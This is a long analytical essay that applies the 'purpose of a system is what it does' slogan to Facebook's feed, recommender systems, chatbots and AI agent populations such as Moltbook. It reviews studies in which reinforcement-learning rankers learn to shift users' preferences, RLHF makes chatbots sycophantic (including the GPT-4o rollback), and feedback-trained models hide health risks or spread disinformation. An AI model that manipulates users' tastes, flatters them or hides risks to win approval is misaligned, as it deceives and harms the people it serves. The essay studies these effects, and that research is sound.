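POSIWID, the acronym in Alexander's title, stands for "the purpose of a system is what it does". Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), coined the phrase. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. By his reasoning, the memos are irrelevant, and if Facebook keeps dividing people, then dividing them is its purpose, whatever its managers intended.

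Beer's own version was less accusatory than this sounds. Quality Digest quotes him as writing that "A good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions", so purpose is something an observer attributes to a system. In one of his examples, a car company moves spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company might see this as a system for keeping little money tied up in stock, but Beer, waiting for his car, sees a system for not supplying spare parts. Similarly, a shoe company could see Facebook as a system for selling advertisements, a retired couple could see it as a system for seeing their grandchildren, and a political scientist could see it as a system for dividing the country. On this reading, the critic's claim can be correct, but so can the others, and none of them explains why Facebook works as it does.

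People now use the saying in at least two ways, which nelhage (2025) separates. It can be advice to analyse what a system does and ignore its alleged purpose, or a reason to suspect that the people in charge want a harm that keeps happening. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are precisely what its designers built it to produce, and concludes that "the machine is never broken".

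Alexander criticized the saying in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that by its logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to treat. The buses are there to carry people, and the emissions are a side effect.

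In his follow-up post, Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, and people sometimes ride motorcycles along its pipes. Both the department and the bus system emit gas and move people. We need a word for the difference between them, and "purpose" is the usual one. He also argues that a claim about purpose should help us predict behaviour. For example, if the hospital were about to reach a 70% cure rate, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back down to 66%.

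Facebook's decisions allow a rough version of this test.

| Decision | If the aim were engagement | If the aim were division |
|---|---|---|
| Give comments more points after comments had fallen (2018) | Expected | Expected only if managers foresaw the arguments |
| Reduce credit for reshares of civic and health posts (2020) | Surprising, unless the cost was small | Surprising |
| Refuse to extend that change if it cost much engagement (2020) | Expected | Managers should refuse even if it cost nothing |
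| Cut the value of the angry reaction to zero | Possible, since engagement did not change | Surprising |
| Expand tests giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts (2021) | Surprising | Surprising |

Engagement predicts the decisions much better than division does, but not perfectly. The 2021 tests make more sense if managers also cared about criticism. Hagey and Horwitz describe the tests as part of a wider effort to reduce political content. They say user surveys had encouraged this effort, which followed public anger about Facebook's role before the attack on the US Capitol.

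### What persistent failure reveals

Many of Alexander's readers defended a more careful version of the saying. They suggested that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider that the people in charge care more about something else the system does achieve. One reader argued that anyone who keeps a system going after learning its results has tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose. He illustrated this with a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his last one, until his neighbour says that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

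Alexander agrees that persistent failure is a reason to consider hidden motives, but objects that the slogan treats them as the only possible explanation. Aashish Reddy defends the slogan in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*. He also suggested in a comment that it works best where bad results come from incentives rather than the difficulty of the task. For example, it fits a civil service that rewards caution better than a hospital that can't cure every cancer.

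By that standard, Facebook's hostile feeds are a fair target. A data scientist proposed limiting distant reshares in April 2019, and the company was still only testing broader changes in August 2021. A lack of ideas can't explain the whole delay. Managers evidently valued engagement more than a calmer feed, at least until pressure on them grew.

But an order of priorities is not a purpose. The man in the joke wants a cat and cares too little about what happens to it, but he doesn't want to feed coyotes. We can blame him for his carelessness without supposing that he would be disappointed if the coyotes left. Likewise, critics can condemn Facebook for accepting hostility to get comments without claiming that it wanted the hostility for its own sake.

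The argument is weaker for polarization than for hostile posts, because Facebook had no proven remedy for polarization. Even removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on it in the 2020 experiment. If Zuckerberg had approved every proposal, the country might have remained just as divided. Facebook was more like the hospital in that respect, so its failure to reduce polarization reveals little about its aims.

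Beer's saying also can't explain persistence, because it treats persistence as evidence of purpose without identifying what causes an effect to persist. And if a system's purpose is whatever it does, the system can't malfunction, so a platform that stopped dividing people would just have acquired a different purpose.

### What polarization contributes now

Philosophers have more precise ways to define functions by what things do now. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini trace the causal-role account to a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins. On this account, we choose a capacity of a whole system, such as the body's ability to deliver oxygen, and explain it by what the parts can do. The heart's function in that explanation is to pump, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions.

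For a platform, the capacity might be earning money from advertisements. If hostility towards the other party makes people reply more, and people who reply more see more advertisements, then polarization has a causal-role function in earning that money. This could be true even if no manager had noticed the effect and no calmer platform had ever existed.

Such functions are easy to find, however, because an analyst can choose any capacity. If hostility drives casual users away, polarization also has a function in the platform's capacity to lose users, so it could have one function in making money and another in losing it. Dong and Piccinini raise the same problem with neurons, which send signals and give off heat. Both are causal roles, but most people would call only the signalling a function.

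A causal role doesn't explain persistence either, since people might stay divided for reasons that have nothing to do with the money.

Malfunction is another difficulty, because a heart that can't pump seems to lose the capacity that gave it its function. Dong and Piccinini describe a reply by the philosopher Brandon Conley, who defines malfunction as failing to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in general pump. Perhaps polarization that didn't raise engagement on one platform would be malfunctioning if polarization raised engagement on most others. But there are few large platforms, and it isn't clear which of them are similar enough to set the standard.

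### Parts that maintain the whole

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a stricter, organizational account, in which a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body sustains the heart. The system must also be a network of different parts that depend on one another, so a candle flame doesn't qualify.

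This account doesn't require rival publics, so it avoids the main obstacle to calling polarization a selected effect. It also addresses persistence directly. Polarization would have a function if it helped to maintain the platform, for instance by attracting engagement that brings in revenue, and if the platform helped to keep people divided. But these conditions closely resemble the maintenance claim, and the evidence that both need is missing.

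Polarization and Facebook also seem to depend on each other less than an organ and a body do. American partisan dislike is older than Facebook and would probably outlast it, whereas a kidney can't last long without a body. Facebook might also survive without polarization, but that wouldn't rule out polarization having a function, since kidneys have a function even though people can live with just one.

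The ranker fits the account better. It holds people's attention, the attention brings in advertising money, and the money pays for the servers and engineers that keep the ranker running. Holding attention is therefore one of its functions. Dividing people would be another only if it also helped keep the company going.

Researchers can apply this approach without knowing a ranker's history. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, point out that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. They also argue that selection is a passive filter that can only preserve traits that already do useful work. Likewise, a ranker must be able to hold attention before it can win an A/B test, so winning can't give it that ability. Defenders of the selected-effects theory can accept this, because their theory explains why the company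 still uses the ranker, not how the ranker holds attention.

The organizational account allows for malfunction, which occurs when a part fails to help maintain the system. Suppose polarization had been helping to maintain Facebook, but Americans came to like the other party more, and Facebook lost so much engagement that it began to fail. The friendlier public would then, oddly, count as a malfunction.

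The oddity comes from treating the public's feelings as part of the platform. Families, jobs and political parties also shape how users feel, so it seems more sensible to treat those feelings as part of the company's environment. Polarization could then help the company without having a function in it. If people became friendlier and revenue fell, Facebook would be like a farm whose crops fail in a dry year even though nothing on the farm has malfunctioned.

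## Systems rewarded for changing their users

Recommendations on a platform compete with one another, unlike publics. When a ranker can show someone any of several posts, its training makes some of those choices more likely and others less likely. If training favours a choice because it changes the user in a way that increases later engagement, then changing the user is a selected effect of that choice. This is the strongest case for saying that a platform's software has the function of changing people, and it depends on how the software learns.

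### Credit for later clicks

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) contrasts two kinds of training. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, receives the correct answer and adjusts to get closer to it next time. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its output affects which situation it faces next. To earn a high total reward, it has to learn to reach situations where high rewards are available. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning teaches a system to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs.

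A ranker trained to predict the next click belongs to the first kind. Its recommendations may well change users, as in the drift model of Kalimeris and colleagues, but the change is a side effect, because training doesn't reward a recommendation for the clicks it makes possible later.

Suppose a ranker shows a reader two posts in a row. The first can be an explainer about a tax bill or an attack on the party that proposed it. The explainer doesn't change her tastes. The attack interests her less, but it gives her a taste for political fights, which the ranker can easily supply.

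| First post | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click on the second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Attack | 30% | 80% | 1.1 |

The next-click ranker shows the explainer. A ranker trained by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each choice. After every choice it moves that estimate towards

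R + γ · Q′

where R is the immediate reward, Q′ is the estimated value of the best choice in the new situation, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At first the ranker knows nothing about the second step, so the attack seems to be worth only 0.3. Once it has learned that readers who saw the attack click on 80% of what comes next, credit passes back to the attack. With γ at 0.9, the attack is worth 0.3 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1.02 and the explainer 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.95, so the ranker shows the attack. If γ is below two-thirds, the explainer wins.

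If her tastes could not change and everything else stayed the same, the attack would be worth only 0.75, and the ranker would go back to the explainer. So training selected the attack for its effect on her tastes. If the attack had also been the more clickable post, both rankers would have shown it, and its effect on her might have made no difference.

Clicks alone wouldn't prove that the attack changed her, because she might have liked political fights all along and the attack might only have revealed a taste that the ranker could then serve. To find out, researchers could show the attack to a random half of a group of similar readers and then offer both halves the same posts. If the half that saw the attack clicked more on the political fights, the attack had changed them.

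### When short-sighted training isn't enough

Before Butlin's paper, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised the same worry in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They observed that a ranker can improve its predictions either by understanding its users better or by making them easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner does not act on it. Training on the next click should keep the incentive to change users hidden.

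The researchers tested this protection with a simple game in which a program cooperates or defects each round. Defecting gains the program half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the current round's reward almost always learned to defect, as they should have. The researchers then trained many of these programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its current reward, because programs that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the researchers chose which to copy. One short-sighted form of Q-learning failed the test even without copying, in three runs out of five, because its successive choices were correlated.

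This qualifies Butlin's contrast, because selection among short-sighted learners can favour far-sighted behaviour. A company selects in a similar way if it trains several next-click rankers and keeps the one with the most engagement after two months. It could end up keeping a ranker that happened to change its users in ways that increased their engagement, although a company compares far fewer versions than these experiments did.

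Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which articles could change readers' interests and their likelihood of returning. Copying the best rankers made interests shift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. Changes in who uses a platform matter for claims about polarization, because its users can become more extreme on average when moderates leave. The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the only finding is that copying strengthened them. To keep each ranker from benefiting from its own earlier effects, they moved it to a different copy of the environment at every step. This remedy worked in the game but not in the news service.

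### Simulated users who can be moved

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering using much the same comparison as the two-step example. A ranker exploits user tampering if it makes a choice it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a ranker that offers each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They drew on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarize people, and assumed that each article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

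The ranker, trained by Q-learning, used the first quarter of the articles mostly to infer which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it showed mainly articles from the opposing side, each of which initially lowered its expected clicks by about 0.3. Then it switched to articles from the user's own side and collected the reward. It did not do this to centrists, whom opposing articles could not polarize in this way. That is good evidence that the polarizing effect explains the strategy.

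A much cruder ranker, which picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Tampering apparently brought little benefit, yet repeated training kept producing it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and would also polarize the user.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. Everyone started near the same point. Users chose less randomly at certain other points, so a ranker could get more engagement from them there. The researchers scored users' choices in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

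| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31%, but users were choosing things that had no value to them, judged by their original tastes. The next-step ranker shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. So a shift in users' tastes doesn't by itself show that training selected for it.

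The penalty raises the problem of which tastes should count. Someone who comes to love jazz at fifty would not want a ranker to hold her to what she liked at forty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem by letting a person's standard for judging outcomes change over time and in response to what the AI does. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

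### What deployed rankers do

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the incentive to shift users' tastes would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice. Companies do use reinforcement learning, and the paper cites work led by YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real systems. But a ranker can raise long-run engagement without changing anyone's tastes, for example by not boring people with the same topic every day.

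A more recent field experiment, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), supplies part of the missing evidence. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that behaviour and shifted their feeds between categories of content, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. So a live recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. However, the campaign caused the initial change, and the recommender did not produce it to increase later rewards. The campaign may also have uncovered interests that users already had, and the paper suggests using such campaigns for that purpose.

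Neither result shows that a deployed ranker has learned to change people's tastes because doing so increases its later reward. X's ranker estimates reactions to one post at a time, so it shouldn't learn such a strategy from its training, though A/B tests could still favour one.

### Was flattery rewarded, or did it come along?

Chatbots also learn from people's reactions. A language model first learns to predict text. In a common next stage, people compare pairs of its responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This can make the chatbot sycophantic, so that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. If training scores each response separately, flattery raises the score immediately, without anyone's tastes having to change. Pleasing the user could then be a selected effect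 of flattery even though changing the user is not.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training increases agreement with false beliefs. When training pushes only weakly towards high scores,

change in agreement ≈ β · Cov(agreement, reward)

Here β is the strength of the push, and the covariance measures how closely agreement and reward go together among the responses the model would have given beforehand. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, agreeing scores one point more than correcting the user, and β is 1. The exact version of the formula gives a new rate of 64%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.7%, so a model that already rejects a false claim almost every time has some protection.

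Shapira and colleagues often found higher rewards for agreement in their experiments. But covariance between agreement and reward doesn't distinguish selection for agreement from selection of agreement as a by-product of selection for something else. If people preferred warm responses, and warm responses usually agreed with the user, agreement would increase even if nobody cared about it. A researcher could check by having people compare equally warm responses, only some of which agree with the user.

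The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

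The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This suggests that training reinforced agreement itself, but it isn't conclusive. The company did not report testing how much each change contributed to the flattery, and people might have given a thumbs-up for a friendlier tone rather than for agreement.

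A second round of selection followed. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet and released the model based on the users' response. This round selected a whole model, which users could have liked for its flattery, its more recent information or both.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post about the episode, argues that such tests will gradually favour chatbots that keep people coming back, whether or not the chatbots help them. Retention is a delayed reward, so a version could win a test by making users dependent. The post concedes that the pressure is weak, since each test yields a single yes or no. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is very little selection compared with training.

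In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people grow tired of flattery. But as the two-step example shows, a system rewarded for later satisfaction also has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories, using 1,024 real examples of each for training. For every example, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned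 to predict what audience members thought of each version.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new examples of each kind and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Extra wins (percentage points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
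|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the paper's most striking result, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task while its posts became more popular, so gaining popularity with this audience did not require more disinformation.

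The method reinforces everything in a winning message, including the parts that didn't help it win. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Simulated customers may have liked the invented detail itself, or they may have liked vivid, specific pitches, and a model that learns to be specific will sometimes make things up.

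Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Deception can explain little of that lead. If 2.6% of the pitches misrepresented the product, and all of those won instead of half, that would add only 1.3 percentage points. Still, training could have favoured the few deceptive pitches because they were deceptive. To find out, researchers would have to compare deceptive pitches with equally vivid honest ones.

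The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased. But disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Neither audience changed in response to what it read, so training could not reward a model for changing its audience.

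In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that possibility. They trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides, and later rates the chatbot. Users who go ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It therefore earned more reward by changing what users did. The researchers call this setting unrealistic.

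In their therapy setting, by contrast, users already wanted to do something harmful and rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, so it could get high ratings without changing them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Averaging over all users could easily hide this effect.

### Each user and the whole public

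In two simulations, reinforcement learning trained rankers to make users easier to engage. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the ranker moved everyone towards the same tastes, while in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, it made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing.

Neither ranker was rewarded for the distance between users. A left-wing user who became more partisan clicked more often whether or not anyone on the right had changed. If every simulated user had been left-wing, showing them right-wing articles would still have increased clicks, and they would all have moved in the same direction. The division of the public was therefore a side effect of the changes in individual users, which were the selected effect.

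The same could happen with chatbots. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to agree strongly with simulated users' political opinions, however extreme. If this made real people surer of their views, the left and the right could move apart, even though training rewarded the model only for each user's approval.

Training would select for division itself only if it rewarded a system for something that depends on the gap between users. Suppose a ranker makes left-wing users more hostile, right-wing users reply angrily to their posts, and these replies become more frequent as the two sides move apart. If training credited the original recommendations with those replies, the ranker could learn to widen the gap. Facebook's old boost for comments further down a chain of reshares did count other people's reactions, but it rewarded a post for how far it would probably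 spread, not for how it would change its readers.

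## Populations of interacting AI agents

A company that trains a ranker or a chatbot decides what to reward, but nobody makes that decision for a whole agent ecosystem, in which many AI agents interact and adapt to one another without one controller. Suppose thousands of people use software agents to shop or post online. Several developers build the agents and the owners give them different tasks, so the agents have no common objective. An agent's behavior may change because it has saved notes on past dealings, its owner has edited its prompt (the written instructions it follows), or its developer has retrained the underlying model. Even if every agent stays the same, the population can change when people switch products.

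People can copy an agent that serves them well and retire one that doesn't. Agents therefore have rivals, unlike a platform's public, so their habits can be selected effects. But agents may also behave alike because they have similar training, imitate one another or follow similar instructions from people.

### Similar answers without contact

Language models can give similar answers without ever interacting. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model produced the same nine words.

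The models exchanged no messages, so they could not have imitated one another during the test, and nothing rewarded them for agreeing. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest that developers may use similar training data or text written by other models. Training on other models' text could create a slow loop, in which common answers accumulate on the web and later models learn from them. The experiment doesn't test for this.

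The similarity is also smaller than it first appears. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues used as their main sign of convergence, because answers to one request share a topic and a format. But pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

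Shared training is the most likely cause of this similarity, though users can partly counteract it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Similarity alone is weak evidence that interacting agents have influenced one another, so researchers need to compare them with copies that have never interacted.

### A convention that sustains itself

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, provide much better evidence of a loop. They made populations of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five rounds but never mentioned a wider population.

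With three of the four models tested, a population agreed on one letter within 15 rounds. The fourth, an older model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in their first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A widely used letter therefore produces matches, and the matches keep agents using it. This satisfies the feedback condition through the agents' memories, without any retraining.

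Matching is arguably a selected effect too, since the letters competed and agents copied them from one another. But any letter can produce matches, so matching explains why the agents had a convention, not why they settled on a particular letter. Larue made the same objection to the claim that people drive on the left because it prevents collisions.

The choice of letter depended partly on the model. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference at first, yet their populations favoured M. This bias appeared only with experience, so testing a new agent on its own would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M and then Q without matching either time chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then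 M, also without matching, chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

The experiment doesn't fully separate reward from imitation, because after a mismatch an agent sees both its lost points and its partner's letter. Researchers could separate them by awarding points for mismatches instead. If agents still converged, imitation would be enough to explain the convention.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it took to overturn a convention by adding agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment on people. All the agents in a population used the same model, so these figures may not apply to populations that mix products from several developers.

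### What produced the patterns on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and became famous within days for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion based on crustaceans. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses about 185,000 active agents and finds that activity was as unevenly distributed as on human sites and that interest in posts faded similarly. However, these patterns had a different and unusual cause on Moltbook.

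Most of Moltbook's agents ran on people's own computers, but they regularly fetched a checklist from the platform's server and followed it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and recovered old versions of the instructions from a web archive. They compared activity before and after six changes.

| Change in the instructions | What followed |
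|---|---|
| Limits on what agents could do on their first day | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | The daily number of cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| A redesigned checklist, including advice not to post "just because it's been a while" | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Large changes followed soon after the new instructions, but there was no control group, so other events may have contributed. The instructions also help explain why 63.4% of all posts appeared in one community. Every example of how to post named that community, and a large number of automated cryptocurrency posts then appeared there. Someone looking only at the totals might have concluded that the agents were following one another.

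The agents' flattering tone and similar descriptions of themselves persisted through all six changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute both to the underlying models, which is plausible, but other things also stayed constant, including the software most agents ran on. Giving the same instructions to agents built on different models would be a better test.

People also told their agents what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect this from the timing of posts, because agents that follow a schedule should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly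 autonomous agent.

However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, during Li's two-week study, Moltbook changed its instructions to agents from checking the site every four hours to every half hour. An agent that posted at every check, for a week on each schedule, would score about 1.24 and appear human-influenced even without any human intervention. The 54.8% figure may therefore be too high. An investigation Li cites provides better evidence of human involvement. It traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

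### Did upvotes reward anything?

Moltbook had upvotes, so it could have had an engagement loop. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for one by dividing each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and checking whether each group was closer in meaning to the previous group's most upvoted posts than to its least upvoted ones. The groups were no closer to the most upvoted posts, and randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same result. Agents' posts also didn't become more like the posts they had commented on. These results are evidence against both reward and imitation as influences on what agents wrote.

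Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach the opposite conclusion. They report that 71% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post. But they also found that agents tended to stray further over their first week, so dividing an agent's history at almost any post might show a similar change. A fairer test would compare the change after the most upvoted post with the change after a randomly chosen one.

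The evidence that upvotes made agents post more has a similar weakness. The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents of middling popularity, but this may be because popular agents stayed active for longer.

The shuffled comparison is more convincing, but it doesn't show that agents can't learn from approval. About half of Moltbook's posts received no upvotes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so agents had little approval to learn from. They also say that agents kept no memory between sessions, although Li and colleagues list memory as a platform feature. If agents had no memory, an upvote could affect later posts only if a person or program edited the agent's instructions. Developers could create a much stronger loop by retraining agents on approval, as El and Zou did with models that competed for simulated audiences.

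Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile Moltbook posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. The agents may have been responding to hostility with hostility, as people do when they answer toxic posts with toxic replies, but some topics may also provoke hostility in both posts and comments. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did receive were mostly neutral, so a loop of hostility among the agents would probably die out quickly.

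### A market that converges on one seller

A market makes selection easier to study because owners have clear reasons to keep or drop an agent. Suppose 10,000 households use shopping agents from three developers to order printer paper. Four sellers offer the same paper at the same price. One of them, Alder, receives 40% of the orders at first and 84% a year later.

Shared training could make agents favour the same seller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products at a time in a mock online shop. Some staplers never sold, but the models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the others chose it about 25% of the time. In newer tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, four shopping agents all picked the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases, according to EconoTimes'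 *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026).

Alder might also just answer faster. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A seller with fast software could take most of the orders even if no agent preferred that seller.

If training or quick replies fully explained Alder's large share, and neither changed, Alder should have had that share from the start. A new version of a model could cause a sudden jump, since Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Google's Gemini substantially changed which products it chose. A gradual rise over a year suggests another cause.

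Suppose that Alder's many orders let it keep paper in local warehouses and deliver sooner than its rivals, much as large shoe factories save money through their size. Because of late deliveries, people drop 5% of the agents that buy from Alder each month and 20% of those that buy elsewhere. They replace the dropped agents with copies of the remaining ones, keeping the same proportion of Alder buyers as among those that remain. Alder's share of the agents rises from 40% to 44% in the first month and reaches 84% after twelve, although no agent changes where it buys.

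In this version, concentration helps maintain itself because it speeds up Alder's deliveries, which protects the agents that buy there. The habit of buying from Alder also has the function of getting paper delivered on time, because it outlasted other habits for that reason. The concentration is not a selected effect, because there is only one market and so it had no rivals to outlast.

If people dropped agents for being rude, and the polite ones happened to favour Alder, the same figures could result. Alder's growing share would then be a side effect of selection for politeness.

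| Claim | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Production: interaction in the market causes the concentration | Unused copies of the same agents, tested alone, choose Alder much less often |
| Maintenance: the concentration helps to sustain itself | Alder delivers faster as its share grows, and agents or their owners respond to the faster delivery |
| Selection: buying from Alder spreads because it brings paper on time | A history of every agent, including the retired ones, shows that people copied or dropped agents because of delivery times |

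The last kind of record would be hard to assemble, because companies may not keep data on products people have abandoned. Even complete records could mislead if something else had caused both the fast deliveries and Alder's popularity.

An experiment could separate the explanations. The marketplace would hide Alder for a month from a random half of the agents that buy from it, so that they start using other sellers, and then list Alder again. The experiment would run in three sets of similar markets. The first set would have no other changes. In the second, every seller would deliver at the same speed from the start of that month. In the third, nobody could replace an agent.

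| What sustains Alder's lead | Ordinary market | Equal delivery times | No replacement of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' training | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| The agents' notes on late deliveries | Recovers | Does not recover | Recovers |
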